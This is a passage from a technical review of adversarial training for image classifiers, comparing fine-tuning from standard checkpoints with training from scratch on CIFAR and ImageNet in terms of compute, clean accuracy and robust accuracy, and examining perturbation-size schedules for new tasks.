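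For wide networks, Croce and Hein's 30-epoch run used nearly the same compute as plain fine-tuning. Their WRN-28-10 took about 330 units and reached 52.0% robust accuracy, 3.3 points more than the plainly fine-tuned WRN-34-10, but its clean accuracy was five points lower, at 82.6%. The choice here is between clean and robust accuracy, and fine-tuning saves compute only if the checkpoint already exists.

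PGD-20 results, which more papers report, suggest a larger difference. Plain fine-tuning by Suzuki and colleagues reached 51.3%, and the fine-tuning results of Jeddi and colleagues and of ATENT in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* also lie between 51.3% and 52.1%, despite very different learning-rate schedules. In contrast, Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% with an early-stopped WRN-28-10 trained from scratch, and ATENT from scratch reached 57.23%. Attack settings vary between papers, so a difference of about a point means little, but a difference of five or six points is harder to explain this way.

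ATENT's from-scratch result comes from the peak of its run, just after the learning-rate cut at epoch 76. The ATENT paper says the fine-tuned network almost retains its clean accuracy but gives no figure, so it is unclear whether higher clean accuracy makes up for the five-point loss of robustness.

Other from-scratch methods go beyond plain PGD training. Suzuki and colleagues list several with the same WRN-34-10 and no extra data.

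| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| LAS-AT | 86.23% | 53.58% |
| AWP | 85.57% | 54.04% |
| S²O | 85.67% | 54.10% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.18% |
| ARREST (fine-tuning) | 90.24% | 50.20% |

ARREST has the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy. It loses about four points of robust accuracy compared with the best of these methods and gains four to five points of clean accuracy. Suzuki and colleagues proposed it to improve this trade-off, not to save compute, and by their measure it does better than the other methods.

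The pattern is more pronounced on CIFAR-100, where ARREST has 73.05% clean and 24.32% robust accuracy, compared with 61.80% and 29.03% for LAS-AT. Suzuki and colleagues ran PGD training from scratch themselves on this dataset and got 59.59% clean and 22.86% robust accuracy. ARREST improves on that baseline by more than 13 points in clean accuracy but only about 1.5 points in robust accuracy.

### Holding the network close to its checkpoint

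ARREST's two constraints are meant to limit the loss of clean accuracy during fine-tuning. Both use the network's representation of an image, meaning the values in its second-to-last layer. The representation to preserve comes from a frozen copy of the standard checkpoint.

The first constraint is a form of distillation, in which one network's outputs or internal values guide the training of another. It adds a penalty to the usual loss:

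$$L_{\text{CE}}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(h(x+\delta;\theta),\,h(x;\theta_s)\big),\qquad d(u,v)=1-\frac{|u\cdot v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here f is the network's output, h is its representation, and θ denotes the weights being trained and θₛ the frozen checkpoint's weights. L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, and λ scales the penalty; Suzuki and colleagues set it to 50. The distance d is 0 when two representations point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The penalty compares the new network's representation of the attacked image with the checkpoint's representation of the clean one, so minimizing it trains the network to represent the attacked image as if it were clean.

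The second constraint, noisy replay, measures the angle between the network's representation of each clean image and the checkpoint's. If the angle is more than 30 degrees, the network trains on the image with random noise instead of an adversarial perturbation. This applies only in the first ten of the 20 epochs, to limit the loss of robustness. Both constraints need some extra forward passes but no extra attack steps.

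Random noise is essential to noisy replay. When Suzuki and colleagues used unmodified clean images instead, clean accuracy stayed high but robustness didn't improve during fine-tuning. They attribute this to the difference between clean and adversarial images, which makes it hard to learn from a mixture of the two. The checkpoint's representations of noisy images are close to those of clean images but shifted slightly towards those of adversarial images.

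On the WRN-34-10, distillation accounts for the whole gain in robust accuracy, from 48.74% to 50.20%. Noisy replay slightly lowers robustness when used alone but raises clean accuracy by 1.4 points. When distillation matched the checkpoint's final outputs instead of its representation, robust accuracy was 49.62%, and when it matched a map of where in the image the network's activity is strongest, robust accuracy was 49.05%.

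Suzuki and colleagues argue that ARREST keeps clean accuracy high by preserving the checkpoint's representations. They support this with the average cosine similarity between the old and new representations of clean test images.

| Training | Similarity to the checkpoint | Clean accuracy, WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from scratch | 0.255 | 87.14% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.753 | 87.54% |
| With noisy replay | 0.764 | 88.94% |
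| With distillation | 0.894 | 88.52% |
| With both | 0.901 | 90.24% |

The two columns don't rise together closely enough to establish this explanation. Noisy replay raises clean accuracy more than distillation does but hardly changes the similarity. A simpler explanation for its gain in clean accuracy is that the network trains on fewer adversarial images.

It is also unclear whether the gain requires starting from the checkpoint's weights. LBGAT trains a robust network from scratch while guiding its outputs towards those of a standard network, and it has the second-highest clean accuracy in the comparison above. A standard checkpoint can therefore help as a guide as well as a starting point. Applying ARREST's distillation to a randomly initialised network would help separate the two effects.

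### The gap to the leaderboard

The most robust networks on CIFAR-10 use far more data and compute than any of these. RobustBench ranks a WRN-94-16 first at 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* trained this very large network on 300 million synthetic images. ARREST trails it by 23.5 points in robust accuracy and 3.4 points in clean accuracy, and plain fine-tuning trails it by 25 points in robust accuracy.

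The second-ranked entry is the same network with an operation called MeanSparse added after training. MeanSparse raises the AutoAttack score to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it lowers the score to 73.10%, below the original network's. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the modified network as the most robust because it compares networks by AutoAttack score alone.

The top of the ranking has been stable for some time. The 98 networks that Bunzel took from this leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the WRN-94-16 first.

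The leaderboard doesn't list training compute, but it can be roughly estimated. The 500 million training samples reported for the leading network, which presumably include repeated images, equal 10,000 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With a ten-step attack, that would be 110,000 units of compute, over 300 times the 320 units for ARREST and its clean phase. Each pass through the leading network also takes seven or eight times as much computation as one through a WRN-34-10, because the network is about three times as deep and 1.6 times as wide. Its total training compute would therefore be more than 2,000 times that of ARREST and its clean phase.

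From-scratch methods with the same network and data as ARREST reach about 54%, only four points more than ARREST. The other 20 points of the 23.5-point gap separate these methods from those that use a much larger network and millions of additional images, so most of the gap isn't due to fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned networks are fairly ordinary compared with the whole leaderboard, where networks average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy in Bunzel's comparison. The WRN-34-10 with plain fine-tuning matches that clean accuracy but is almost five points less robust. Bunzel also estimates that robust networks average 7.6 points less clean accuracy than standard networks of the same or a similar design. The WRN-34-10 loses 7.8 points with plain fine-tuning but only 5.1 with ARREST.

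Additional data can help fine-tuning too, particularly if the adversarial phase uses it. Jeddi and colleagues added images only to the clean training phase and gained little robustness on CIFAR-10. Suzuki and colleagues labelled extra images with a standard classifier, used them in adversarial fine-tuning, and reached 93.17% clean and 55.73% robust accuracy. Training from scratch with the same extra images gave 91.62% and 54.81%.

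This is better evidence for starting from a standard checkpoint than the comparison with the 2017 network, because Suzuki and colleagues specify the schedule for training from scratch and additional data makes robust overfitting less of a concern. Rice and colleagues found no severe overfitting with such data, although robust accuracy varied a lot between epochs. But ARREST needed 100 epochs of fine-tuning here, against 200 from scratch, so it only halved the adversarial phase. The gain also includes the effect of the two constraints, so it doesn't show that plain fine-tuning would have beaten training from scratch.

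### When the checkpoint is already robust

Some work also called adversarial fine-tuning starts from an adversarially trained network. Croce and Hein cite Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) and Chen and colleagues (2020) as finding that pretraining improves adversarial robustness. In adversarial pretraining, the network learns from attacked images before fine-tuning, sometimes on a task that needs no labels. The main aim is a more robust final network, and any saving in compute depends on reusing the checkpoint.

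Adversarial pretraining saves less compute because every pretraining epoch also runs the full attack. If the pretraining set has a million images, a single adversarial pass over it takes as much compute as 20 adversarial epochs on CIFAR-10, which is the length of ARREST's entire adversarial phase.

Training a ResNet-18 against ℓ∞ attacks for 80 epochs and then fine-tuning it with E-AT for 15 takes about 14,500 seconds at the epoch times that Croce and Hein report. Training it with E-AT from scratch for 80 epochs takes about 12,800 seconds. Union robustness is 43.2% with fine-tuning and 42.4% from scratch, a difference close to the variation between runs. Someone who needs only this one network therefore saves no time by training a robust checkpoint first.

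The time saved also depends on the baseline. MAX, which runs all three attacks on every batch and trains on the most damaging one, reaches 44.0% from scratch but takes about 37,300 seconds. Training the robust checkpoint and fine-tuning it takes 2.6 times less time in total than MAX. That saving comes mainly from E-AT's faster training, since E-AT from scratch takes even less time.

Starting from a public robust checkpoint also saves compute, as starting from a public standard checkpoint does. Croce and Hein took a WRN-70-16 that had 65.6% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but only 8.1% in the union. Three epochs of E-AT raised the union figure to 51.2%, while ℓ∞ robustness fell by 11.3 points. Each epoch with additional data took over 10,000 seconds on this network, so the three epochs took more than eight hours. At that speed, training such a network from scratch for 80 epochs would take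 more than nine days.

Adversarial fine-tuning evidently takes much less training when the checkpoint is already robust, even to a different kind of attack. A ResNet-18 trained against ℓ1 attacks began with 22.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, and three epochs of ℓ∞ training raised this to 44.2%, with 82.7% clean accuracy. The ResNet-18 that Suzuki and colleagues fine-tuned from a standard checkpoint needed 20 epochs to reach 45.36%. However, the three epochs don't include the earlier adversarial training against ℓ1 attacks.

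## ImageNet: a standard checkpoint as the start of a long adversarial run

Most of the CIFAR comparisons set a fine-tuned network against a baseline from another paper. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) made a more direct comparison by training the same networks for the same number of adversarial epochs, once from random weights and once from a standard checkpoint. After 50 epochs, those that started from the checkpoint were 4.5 to 9.9 points more robust. But their robustness was still rising, and longer runs by other groups suggest that networks trained from random weights eventually catch up.

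### Equal epochs, different starting weights

Singh and colleagues used a perturbation size of 4/255, which is standard for ImageNet and twice what Jeddi and colleagues used. They attacked each batch with two steps of APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on 5,000 images. They kept the checkpoint from each run that was most robust on 4,000 other images, so robust overfitting can't explain the differences.

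Singh and colleagues tested three designs. ConvNeXt-T is a convolutional network updated with ideas from transformers, and ViT-S is a small vision transformer. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the layout of a vision transformer but uses convolutions instead of attention. They trained each design with two stems, the layers that first process the image. The usual stem cuts the image into separate patches, while a convolutional stem shrinks it gradually through several small layers.

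The table gives robust accuracy as they added one change after another.

| Network | Random weights, 50 epochs | Standard checkpoint, 50 epochs | Heavy augmentation added | Extended to 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 44.2% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 45.9% |
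| ViT-S | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

Starting from the standard checkpoint also raised clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4 points. The effect on accuracy under attacks that the networks had not trained against was less consistent. With the usual stem, ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks rose from 28.9% to 42.4%, but ViT-S's fell from 35.5% to 34.5%.

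Singh and colleagues attribute the gains to easier optimisation. Adversarial training on ImageNet sometimes fails completely, and a network that already classifies clean images well gets through the early epochs more easily. In the table, ViT-S and Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which are known to be harder to train, gained more than ConvNeXt-T, which fits this explanation.

Although this run started from a standard checkpoint, its learning rate schedule was typical of full training rather than light fine-tuning. The rate rose to 0.001 over ten epochs, then decayed along a cosine curve. That peak is twice the one in the ten-epoch recipe and within the range researchers use to train such networks from scratch on clean images.

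Two runs with the same number of adversarial epochs also differ in total compute if only one starts from a standard checkpoint. With two attack steps, an adversarial epoch takes three times as much compute as a clean one, so 300 clean epochs, a common length for these networks, take as much compute as 100 adversarial ones. A from-scratch run with the same total compute as 300 clean epochs plus 50 adversarial ones would therefore last 150 adversarial epochs instead of 50.

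The networks with convolutional stems needed further clean training because no public checkpoints existed for them. Singh and colleagues copied public weights into the rest of the network, gave the new stem random weights, and trained the small networks on clean images for another 100 epochs. The largest gain in the table, 9.9 points for ViT-S, includes the benefit of those extra epochs. The experiment therefore measures how much a checkpoint helps when the compute used to train it isn't counted, and doesn't test whether clean epochs are a better use of compute than more adversarial ones.

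### Heavy data augmentation

Augmentation randomly alters the training images so that the network sees more variety. The heavy augmentation used here includes RandAugment (random colour changes and distortions), MixUp (blending two images and their labels) and CutMix (pasting part of one image into another). Ordinary ImageNet training depends on such methods, but earlier groups had found that these methods made adversarial training collapse or diverge.

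Training failed when Singh and colleagues used heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random weights. With a standard checkpoint, they could use it from the first epoch, and it added about five points of robust accuracy to both versions of ConvNeXt-T. If we attribute this gain to the checkpoint as well, the checkpoint accounts for an increase of more than nine points, from 37.1% to 46.5%. The other two designs gained almost nothing from augmentation in 50 epochs, probably because harder training images require a longer run.

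Heavy augmentation can also work without a standard checkpoint. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trained ConvNeXts and Swin transformers from random weights for 300 epochs with RandAugment and MixUp. (Swin transformers compare image patches within small windows instead of across the whole image.) For a small Swin, RandAugment added 1.0 point of robust accuracy and MixUp added another 5.2. These runs were longer and had a lower peak learning rate and a different batch size, so it is unclear which difference prevented failure. Heavy augmentation seems to need the checkpoint only in a short run.

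### What another 250 epochs add

Extending training from 50 to 300 epochs added 2.0 to 5.7 points, with the smallest gains for ConvNeXt-T. Robustness was therefore still improving after 50 epochs, five times the length of the recipe by Jeddi and colleagues. Longer training helps on the full ImageNet, although Mo and colleagues had concluded from CIFAR-10 and Imagenette that it doesn't.

The later points take much more compute than the earlier ones. Singh and colleagues report these results for ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem, all starting from a standard checkpoint.

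| Adversarial epochs | Attack steps | Units of compute | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 46.4% |
| 50 | 2 | 150 | 47.5% |
| 300 | 2 | 900 | 49.5% |
| 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 50.2% |

Using twelve times the compute raises robust accuracy by 3.8 points, so a short run won't produce the most robust network. But there is good reason to stop early if 46% robust accuracy is enough.

Singh and colleagues similarly write that short fine-tuning of standard checkpoints had not achieved robustness comparable to full adversarial training in earlier work. They cite Jeddi and colleagues and the E-AT experiments of Croce and Hein, who are Singh's two coauthors. Their own method also starts from a standard checkpoint but trains for longer.

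They did not train any of the six networks from random weights for 300 epochs, so their experiment doesn't show whether the checkpoint's advantage lasts. Liu and colleagues trained a Swin-B from random weights for that long and reached 57.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. When they started from a checkpoint trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of 14 million images, they reached 57.4%. They used only 1,000 test images, so a difference of 0.1 points is far too small to mean anything. But the network that started from the checkpoint was about as robust after 100 epochs as the other was after 300.

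This suggests that starting from a standard checkpoint shortens a long adversarial run, perhaps by a factor of three, without making the final network more robust. With three attack steps, stopping at 100 epochs takes 400 units of compute instead of 1,200. One pass over ImageNet-21k takes as much compute as 11 passes over ImageNet, so training that checkpoint first would use up the 800 saved units in about 73 such passes.

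### Fifty epochs against three hundred

Singh and colleagues also highlight that one of their larger networks, a ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem trained for 50 epochs, beat a ViT-B that Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal had trained from random weights for 300 epochs. Both runs used two attack steps, so they used 150 and 900 units of compute, respectively, a sixfold difference. But the networks have different architectures, and the 150 units exclude all clean training.

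The next table adds other networks of similar size. The totals that include clean training assume 300 epochs for each public checkpoint, plus the 50 epochs Singh and colleagues used to adapt large networks to a new stem.

| Network and starting weights | Adversarial epochs | Attack steps | Units | Units with clean training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, random | 300 | 2 | 900 | 900 | 76.6% | 53.5% |
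| ViT-B, standard | 50 | 2 | 150 | 450 | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, standard | 50 | 2 | 150 | 450 | 75.6% | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem, standard | 50 | 2 | 150 | 500 | 75.3% | 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem, standard | 250 | 2 | 750 | 1,100 | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, random (Liu and colleagues) | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 76.0% | 55.8% |

The ViT-B trained for 50 epochs from a standard checkpoint was 3.5 points less robust and 3.3 points less accurate on clean images than the ViT-B trained for 300 epochs from random weights. ConvNeXt-B's better result than the older ViT-B therefore depends on its architecture, because the checkpoint alone wasn't enough for the new ViT-B to match the older one.

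Comparing two ConvNeXt-B models gives a similar result. The 50-epoch run from a standard checkpoint used an eighth of the compute of Liu and colleagues' run and ended 1.5 points less robust. That is an attractive trade-off if the checkpoint is already available, but counting the checkpoint's clean training reduces the saving from eightfold to 2.7-fold.

At about equal robustness, the saving is much smaller. The 250-epoch run from a standard checkpoint was slightly more robust than the from-scratch run by Liu and colleagues and used 750 units of compute instead of 1,200, a 1.6-fold saving. Part of that saving comes from using two attack steps instead of three, and including the checkpoint's clean training raises the 750 units to 1,100, which nearly eliminates it. The convolutional stem probably has little effect on this comparison, since it barely changed ConvNeXt-B's ℓ∞ robustness after 50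 epochs.

### From 4/255 to 8/255

Singh and colleagues then took three of their networks that were robust at 4/255 and fine-tuned them for 25 epochs at 8/255. The peak learning rate was 0.0001, a tenth of the rate they used when starting from standard checkpoints. The ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem reached 71.7% clean accuracy and 33.2% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best earlier network in their comparison had 69.2% and 28.7%. It was a large transformer that Debenedetti and colleagues had trained from random weights for 110 epochs at 8/255.

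Fine-tuning explains only part of this lead. The ConvNeXt-B trained for 250 epochs at 4/255 already had 30.4% accuracy at 8/255, without any training at that perturbation size, and 75.9% clean accuracy. The fine-tuned network started from the 50-epoch version, so comparing the two doesn't show exactly what fine-tuning changed. Still, its accuracy at 8/255 was less than three points higher than the 250-epoch network's, and its clean accuracy was more than four points lower.

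### Whether a better clean checkpoint helps

Jeddi and colleagues found that starting from a checkpoint trained on about a billion images, rather than an ordinary ImageNet checkpoint, raised robust accuracy by 7.5 points. Singh and colleagues found no benefit from ImageNet-21k when they compared checkpoints trained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet with checkpoints trained on ImageNet alone. Robust accuracy changed by +0.2 points for ConvNeXt-T after 50 epochs, −0.3 after 300, and −0.4 for ViT-B after 50. With 5,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so none of these changes differs meaningfully from zero, although a gain of 7.5 points would have been obvious.

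The two experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Jeddi and colleagues | Singh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B |
| Larger clean training set | About a billion images | 14 million images |
| Adversarial epochs | 10 | 50 or 300 |
| Augmentation in the adversarial phase | Not described as heavy | Heavy |
| Perturbation size | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| Test | PGD | AutoAttack |
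| Change in clean accuracy | +5.0 points | +0.2 to +0.6 points |
| Change in robust accuracy | +7.5 points | −0.4 to +0.2 points |

The size of the clean training set is one possible explanation, since a billion images is about 70 times as many as ImageNet-21k contains. The checkpoints in the second experiment may also have been too similar before adversarial training for much of an advantage to carry over. In tests by Liu and colleagues, pretraining on ImageNet-21k raised clean accuracy by only about two points, from 83.8% to 85.8% for ConvNeXt-B and from 83.4% to 85.1% for Swin-B.

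The length of the adversarial phase seems at least as important. A network can't move far from its checkpoint in ten epochs with a rapidly falling learning rate, so the quality of that checkpoint should affect the result. It can relearn much more in 50 epochs at a high rate. Liu and colleagues saw forgetting with their ImageNet-21k checkpoint, whose clean accuracy fell at the start of adversarial training and then recovered only partly. Fine-tuning from the ordinary and ImageNet-21k checkpoints for ten epochs, with everything else unchanged, would test whether length matters this much. If the ImageNet-21k checkpoint then gave the better result, training length would explain most of the disagreement.

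Some kinds of pretraining didn't help even early in the run. SimMIM trains a network to fill in hidden parts of clean images. A Swin-B that started from SimMIM weights learned at about the same pace as one that started from random weights, and it ended at 55.9%, compared with 57.3% for random weights. A ViT-B that started from CLIP's image encoder reached only 42.8% robust accuracy, compared with 49.7% from random weights. Liu and colleagues think that training had to rebuild the image encoder once it was separated from CLIP's text encoder. CLIP was trained on far more images than ImageNet-21k contains, so we can't predict the benefit from the size of the clean training set alone.

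### The most robust ImageNet classifiers

The strongest networks on ImageNet come from long adversarial runs, most of which started from random weights. The compute figures below are from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and exclude the clean training of checkpoints. One unit in the table is 10¹⁹ floating-point operations.

| Network | Starting weights | Images seen in adversarial training | Compute | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, ε = 4/255 |
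|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem (Singh and colleagues) | Standard | 128 million (100 epochs) | 1.8 | 77.0% | 57.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L (Liu and colleagues) | Random | 384 million (300 epochs) | 5.3 | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Swin-L (Liu and colleagues) | Random | 384 million (300 epochs) | 5.3 | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ViT-H (Wang and colleagues) | Random | About 5.2 billion | 39.6 | 83.9% | 69.8% |
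| ViT-g (Wang and colleagues) | Random | About 5.2 billion | 63.4 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The two ConvNeXt-L rows are further evidence that a standard checkpoint mainly shortens training. The run that started from one reached nearly the same robustness with a third of the adversarial epochs. If the checkpoint took 300 clean epochs and the new stem 50, counting them reduces the saving from threefold to 1.6-fold.

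The remaining gap of 0.8 points is smaller than the effect of changing the image size at test time. Testing Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-L on images of 320 by 320 pixels instead of 224 by 224 raised its robust accuracy from 57.7% to 59.4% without further training. Differences of a point or two between leading networks are therefore weak evidence about the effect of their starting weights.

Swin-L's score matches the 59.56% that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) report in *MeanSparse* for the top ImageNet network on RobustBench at the time. They raised that network's score to 62.12% without changing its trained weights. Their method computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each internal channel over the training set, then replaces every value within ασ of the mean with μ. The idea is that small variations near the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker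 can exploit them. They search for the α that gives the most robustness while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged.

The 62.12% figure should be treated with some caution because an adapted attack erased the method's gain on CIFAR-10. The operation is flat near the mean, so gradients vanish there, which can cause the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack to miss adversarial examples. For this reason, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) accept adapted attacks alongside AutoAttack in *RobustBench* and look for the lowest robust accuracy found for each network.

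Other entries build on these robust checkpoints. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet networks as of February 2025 and found three built on the ConvNeXt-L or Swin-L checkpoints. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes an ensemble that combines a Swin-L with a large ConvNeXt. Such entries inherit the robustness of a 300-epoch run, so the small amount of compute they add doesn't show that robustness takes little compute to produce.

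*MIMIR* (2023) also pretrains models to fill in hidden parts of images, but adapts the method for adversarial robustness. It reports results comparable to or better than the best on RobustBench. Liu and colleagues' poor result with SimMIM pretraining on clean images therefore does not necessarily apply to every method of this kind.

### Training on billions of attacked images

Wang and colleagues' method, AdvXL, uses the larger dataset in the adversarial phase itself. Its image encoder starts from random weights. The web images have captions instead of class labels, so the encoder learns to match each attacked image to an embedding of its caption. A frozen text encoder, pretrained on clean image-text pairs, produces these embeddings.

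To reduce the compute this takes, the first and longest stage uses small images and weak attacks. A much shorter second stage adversarially fine-tunes the resulting checkpoint, which is already partly robust, using full-sized images and PGD-3. For a ViT-B on ImageNet, first-stage training at 112 by 112 pixels with a single attack step gave 39.3% accuracy under PGD-20. Fine-tuning at 224 by 224 pixels raised this to 52.5%. Wang and colleagues found that using the same extra compute for a longer first stage worked much less well.

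Weakening the attack in the first stage did not affect the final accuracy, which was 52.5% with one attack step, 52.6% with two and 52.5% with three. Using small images in that stage took a quarter of the compute of using full-size images but lowered accuracy slightly, as full-size images led to 54.5%.

Wang and colleagues also separated the effect of more varied data from that of longer training. A ViT-L trained on ImageNet alone had 54.7% accuracy under PGD-20. Adding ImageNet-21k while keeping the number of images processed in training the same raised accuracy to 56.1%, and tripling the length of the first stage then raised it to 58.3%. So adversarial training on ImageNet-21k helps robustness, even though Singh and colleagues gained nothing from using it in the clean phase.

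The largest network, ViT-g, has about a billion weights. Its first stage used 5.12 billion training samples from a web collection, equivalent to 4,000 passes over ImageNet. It reached 71.0%, 11.4 points above Swin-L, with 12 times the compute. According to Wang and colleagues, training at full image size with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times more compute than ViT-g's training did. Their method reduces the compute used in most of the adversarial phase, whereas fine-tuning a standard checkpoint replaces part of that phase with clean training.

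## Fine-tuning on a new task: perturbation schedules, cheaper attacks and partial updates

People who download an ImageNet classifier often need it to recognise other classes, such as car models or bird species. They usually replace the network's last layer, called the head, with a randomly initialised one and train the network on images of the new classes. If that training is adversarial, the network has to learn the new task and robustness at the same time.

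Mo and colleagues managed this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten very different classes. Many practical tasks are harder. The Aircraft dataset, for example, has only 3,334 training images for 100 variants of aircraft, many of which look alike. On a task like this, adversarial fine-tuning at a fixed perturbation size can produce a network that is neither accurate nor robust.

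### How a fixed perturbation size delays learning

In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues fine-tuned six standard checkpoints, including two CLIP image encoders, on five small datasets: Aircraft, Cars (196 models), CUB (200 bird species), Dogs (120 breeds) and Caltech256 (257 categories, mostly everyday objects). They trained all the weights for 50 epochs with seven-step APGD attacks.

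They first adversarially fine-tuned a ViT and a Swin transformer with a fixed perturbation size, as is usual, and compared them with the same networks after ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy was up to 14 points lower even at a perturbation size of 1/255, and at least 10 points lower in every case at 4/255. At larger sizes, it sometimes ended below 5%.

The networks also began to learn much later than in ordinary fine-tuning, where validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. With a fixed perturbation size of 4/255, validation accuracy first passed 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. By epoch 30 of 50, a cosine learning rate has fallen to roughly a third of its peak, so a network that starts this late has fewer epochs left and makes smaller updates in them.

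The correlation between the length of the delay and the final loss of accuracy was above 0.9. This is consistent with the delay causing the loss, but a hard task could also cause both. A longer run at a fixed perturbation size would help separate the two explanations. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open whether the delay is the only cause.

The loss curves for Swin on Cars hint at what happens during the delay. For the first 20 epochs, the adversarial loss barely fell and the clean loss stayed almost equal to it. A network that gives nearly the same output for every image would behave this way. It couldn't tell the classes apart, but an attacker could hardly change its output either. Early in training, when the head is still random, an output that barely depends on the image may be the easiest way to limit the damage from a full-strength attack.

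### Raising the perturbation size gradually

The remedy that Ngnawé and colleagues propose is to teach the task first and bring in the attack slowly. If ε_g is the target perturbation size, training in epoch t uses ε(t) = α(t)·ε_g, where

$$\alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[6pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

They set T₁ to 12 and T₂ to 37. The network trains on clean images for about the first quarter of the run, on linearly growing perturbations for the next half, and on full-strength perturbations for the last quarter. They chose both values based on the Swin runs on Aircraft, the worst case, and used them in every run.

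These are the results for Swin at 4/255, with robust accuracy measured under ten steps of APGD.

| Dataset | Fixed: clean | Fixed: robust | Schedule: clean | Schedule: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| Cars | 60.2% | 29.7% | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| CUB | 72.3% | 41.9% | 82.3% | 41.6% |
| Caltech256 | 80.0% | 57.2% | 85.4% | 56.4% |
| Dogs | 61.9% | 26.9% | 72.7% | 24.3% |

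On Aircraft and Cars, the schedule improves both clean and robust accuracy by a wide margin. On the other three datasets, where the fixed perturbation size already works, the schedule raises clean accuracy by 5 to 11 points and lowers robust accuracy slightly. The fixed perturbation size gives higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 combinations of six checkpoints and five datasets.

At 8/255, the fixed approach usually fails, and the schedule gives higher robust accuracy in all but three combinations. Averaged over the six checkpoints, robust accuracy rises from 2.5% to 28.5% on Cars, but only from 5.7% to 8.6% on Dogs. The schedule therefore restores clean accuracy much more reliably than it makes the model robust.

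AutoAttack, a stronger test, lowered the scheduled Swin's robust accuracy only slightly, from 32.0% to 31.4% on Aircraft and from 43.2% to 42.0% on Cars. The schedule also doesn't seem to have benefited from better tuning, because Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay only for the fixed perturbation size, then reused those values with the schedule.

Imagenette is a useful check because the checkpoints were already trained on its classes in ImageNet. Swin reached 97.2% clean and 85.1% robust accuracy with a fixed perturbation size of 4/255, and 98.6% and 85.5% with the schedule. The large failures therefore come from learning unfamiliar classes under attack, and are weak evidence against fine-tuning a checkpoint on the task it was trained for.

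The schedule also uses less compute if the program skips the attack while the perturbation size is zero. With seven attack steps, 50 adversarial epochs take 400 units, while 12 clean and 38 adversarial epochs take 316, a saving of 21%.

### The slope matters more than the clean start

Ngnawé and colleagues varied both settings for Swin on Cars at 4/255.

| Perturbation schedule | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
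|---|---|---|
| Full size from the start | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| Rises from epoch 0 to 30 | 78.4% | 44.7% |
| Rises from epoch 0 to 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| Rises from epoch 5 to 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| Rises from epoch 12 to 30 | 83.0% | 47.3% |
| Rises from epoch 12 to 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| Rises from epoch 12 to 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% |
| Jumps to full size at epoch 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Raising the perturbation size gradually, without any clean epochs, already gives most of the benefit. Compared with the default schedule, raising it between epochs 5 and 25 adds 5.4 points of robust accuracy but loses 3.6 points of clean accuracy. That schedule leaves twice as many epochs at full perturbation size. A user who cares mainly about robustness would probably do better to reach full size before epoch 37.

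In the last row, the network had learned the task by epoch 12, but an abrupt switch to 4/255 then destroyed what it had learned, and it did not recover during the rest of the run. This is surprising because the ten-epoch recipe of Jeddi and colleagues and the 20-epoch fine-tuning in ARREST also switch abruptly, from fully trained networks and to the larger 8/255.

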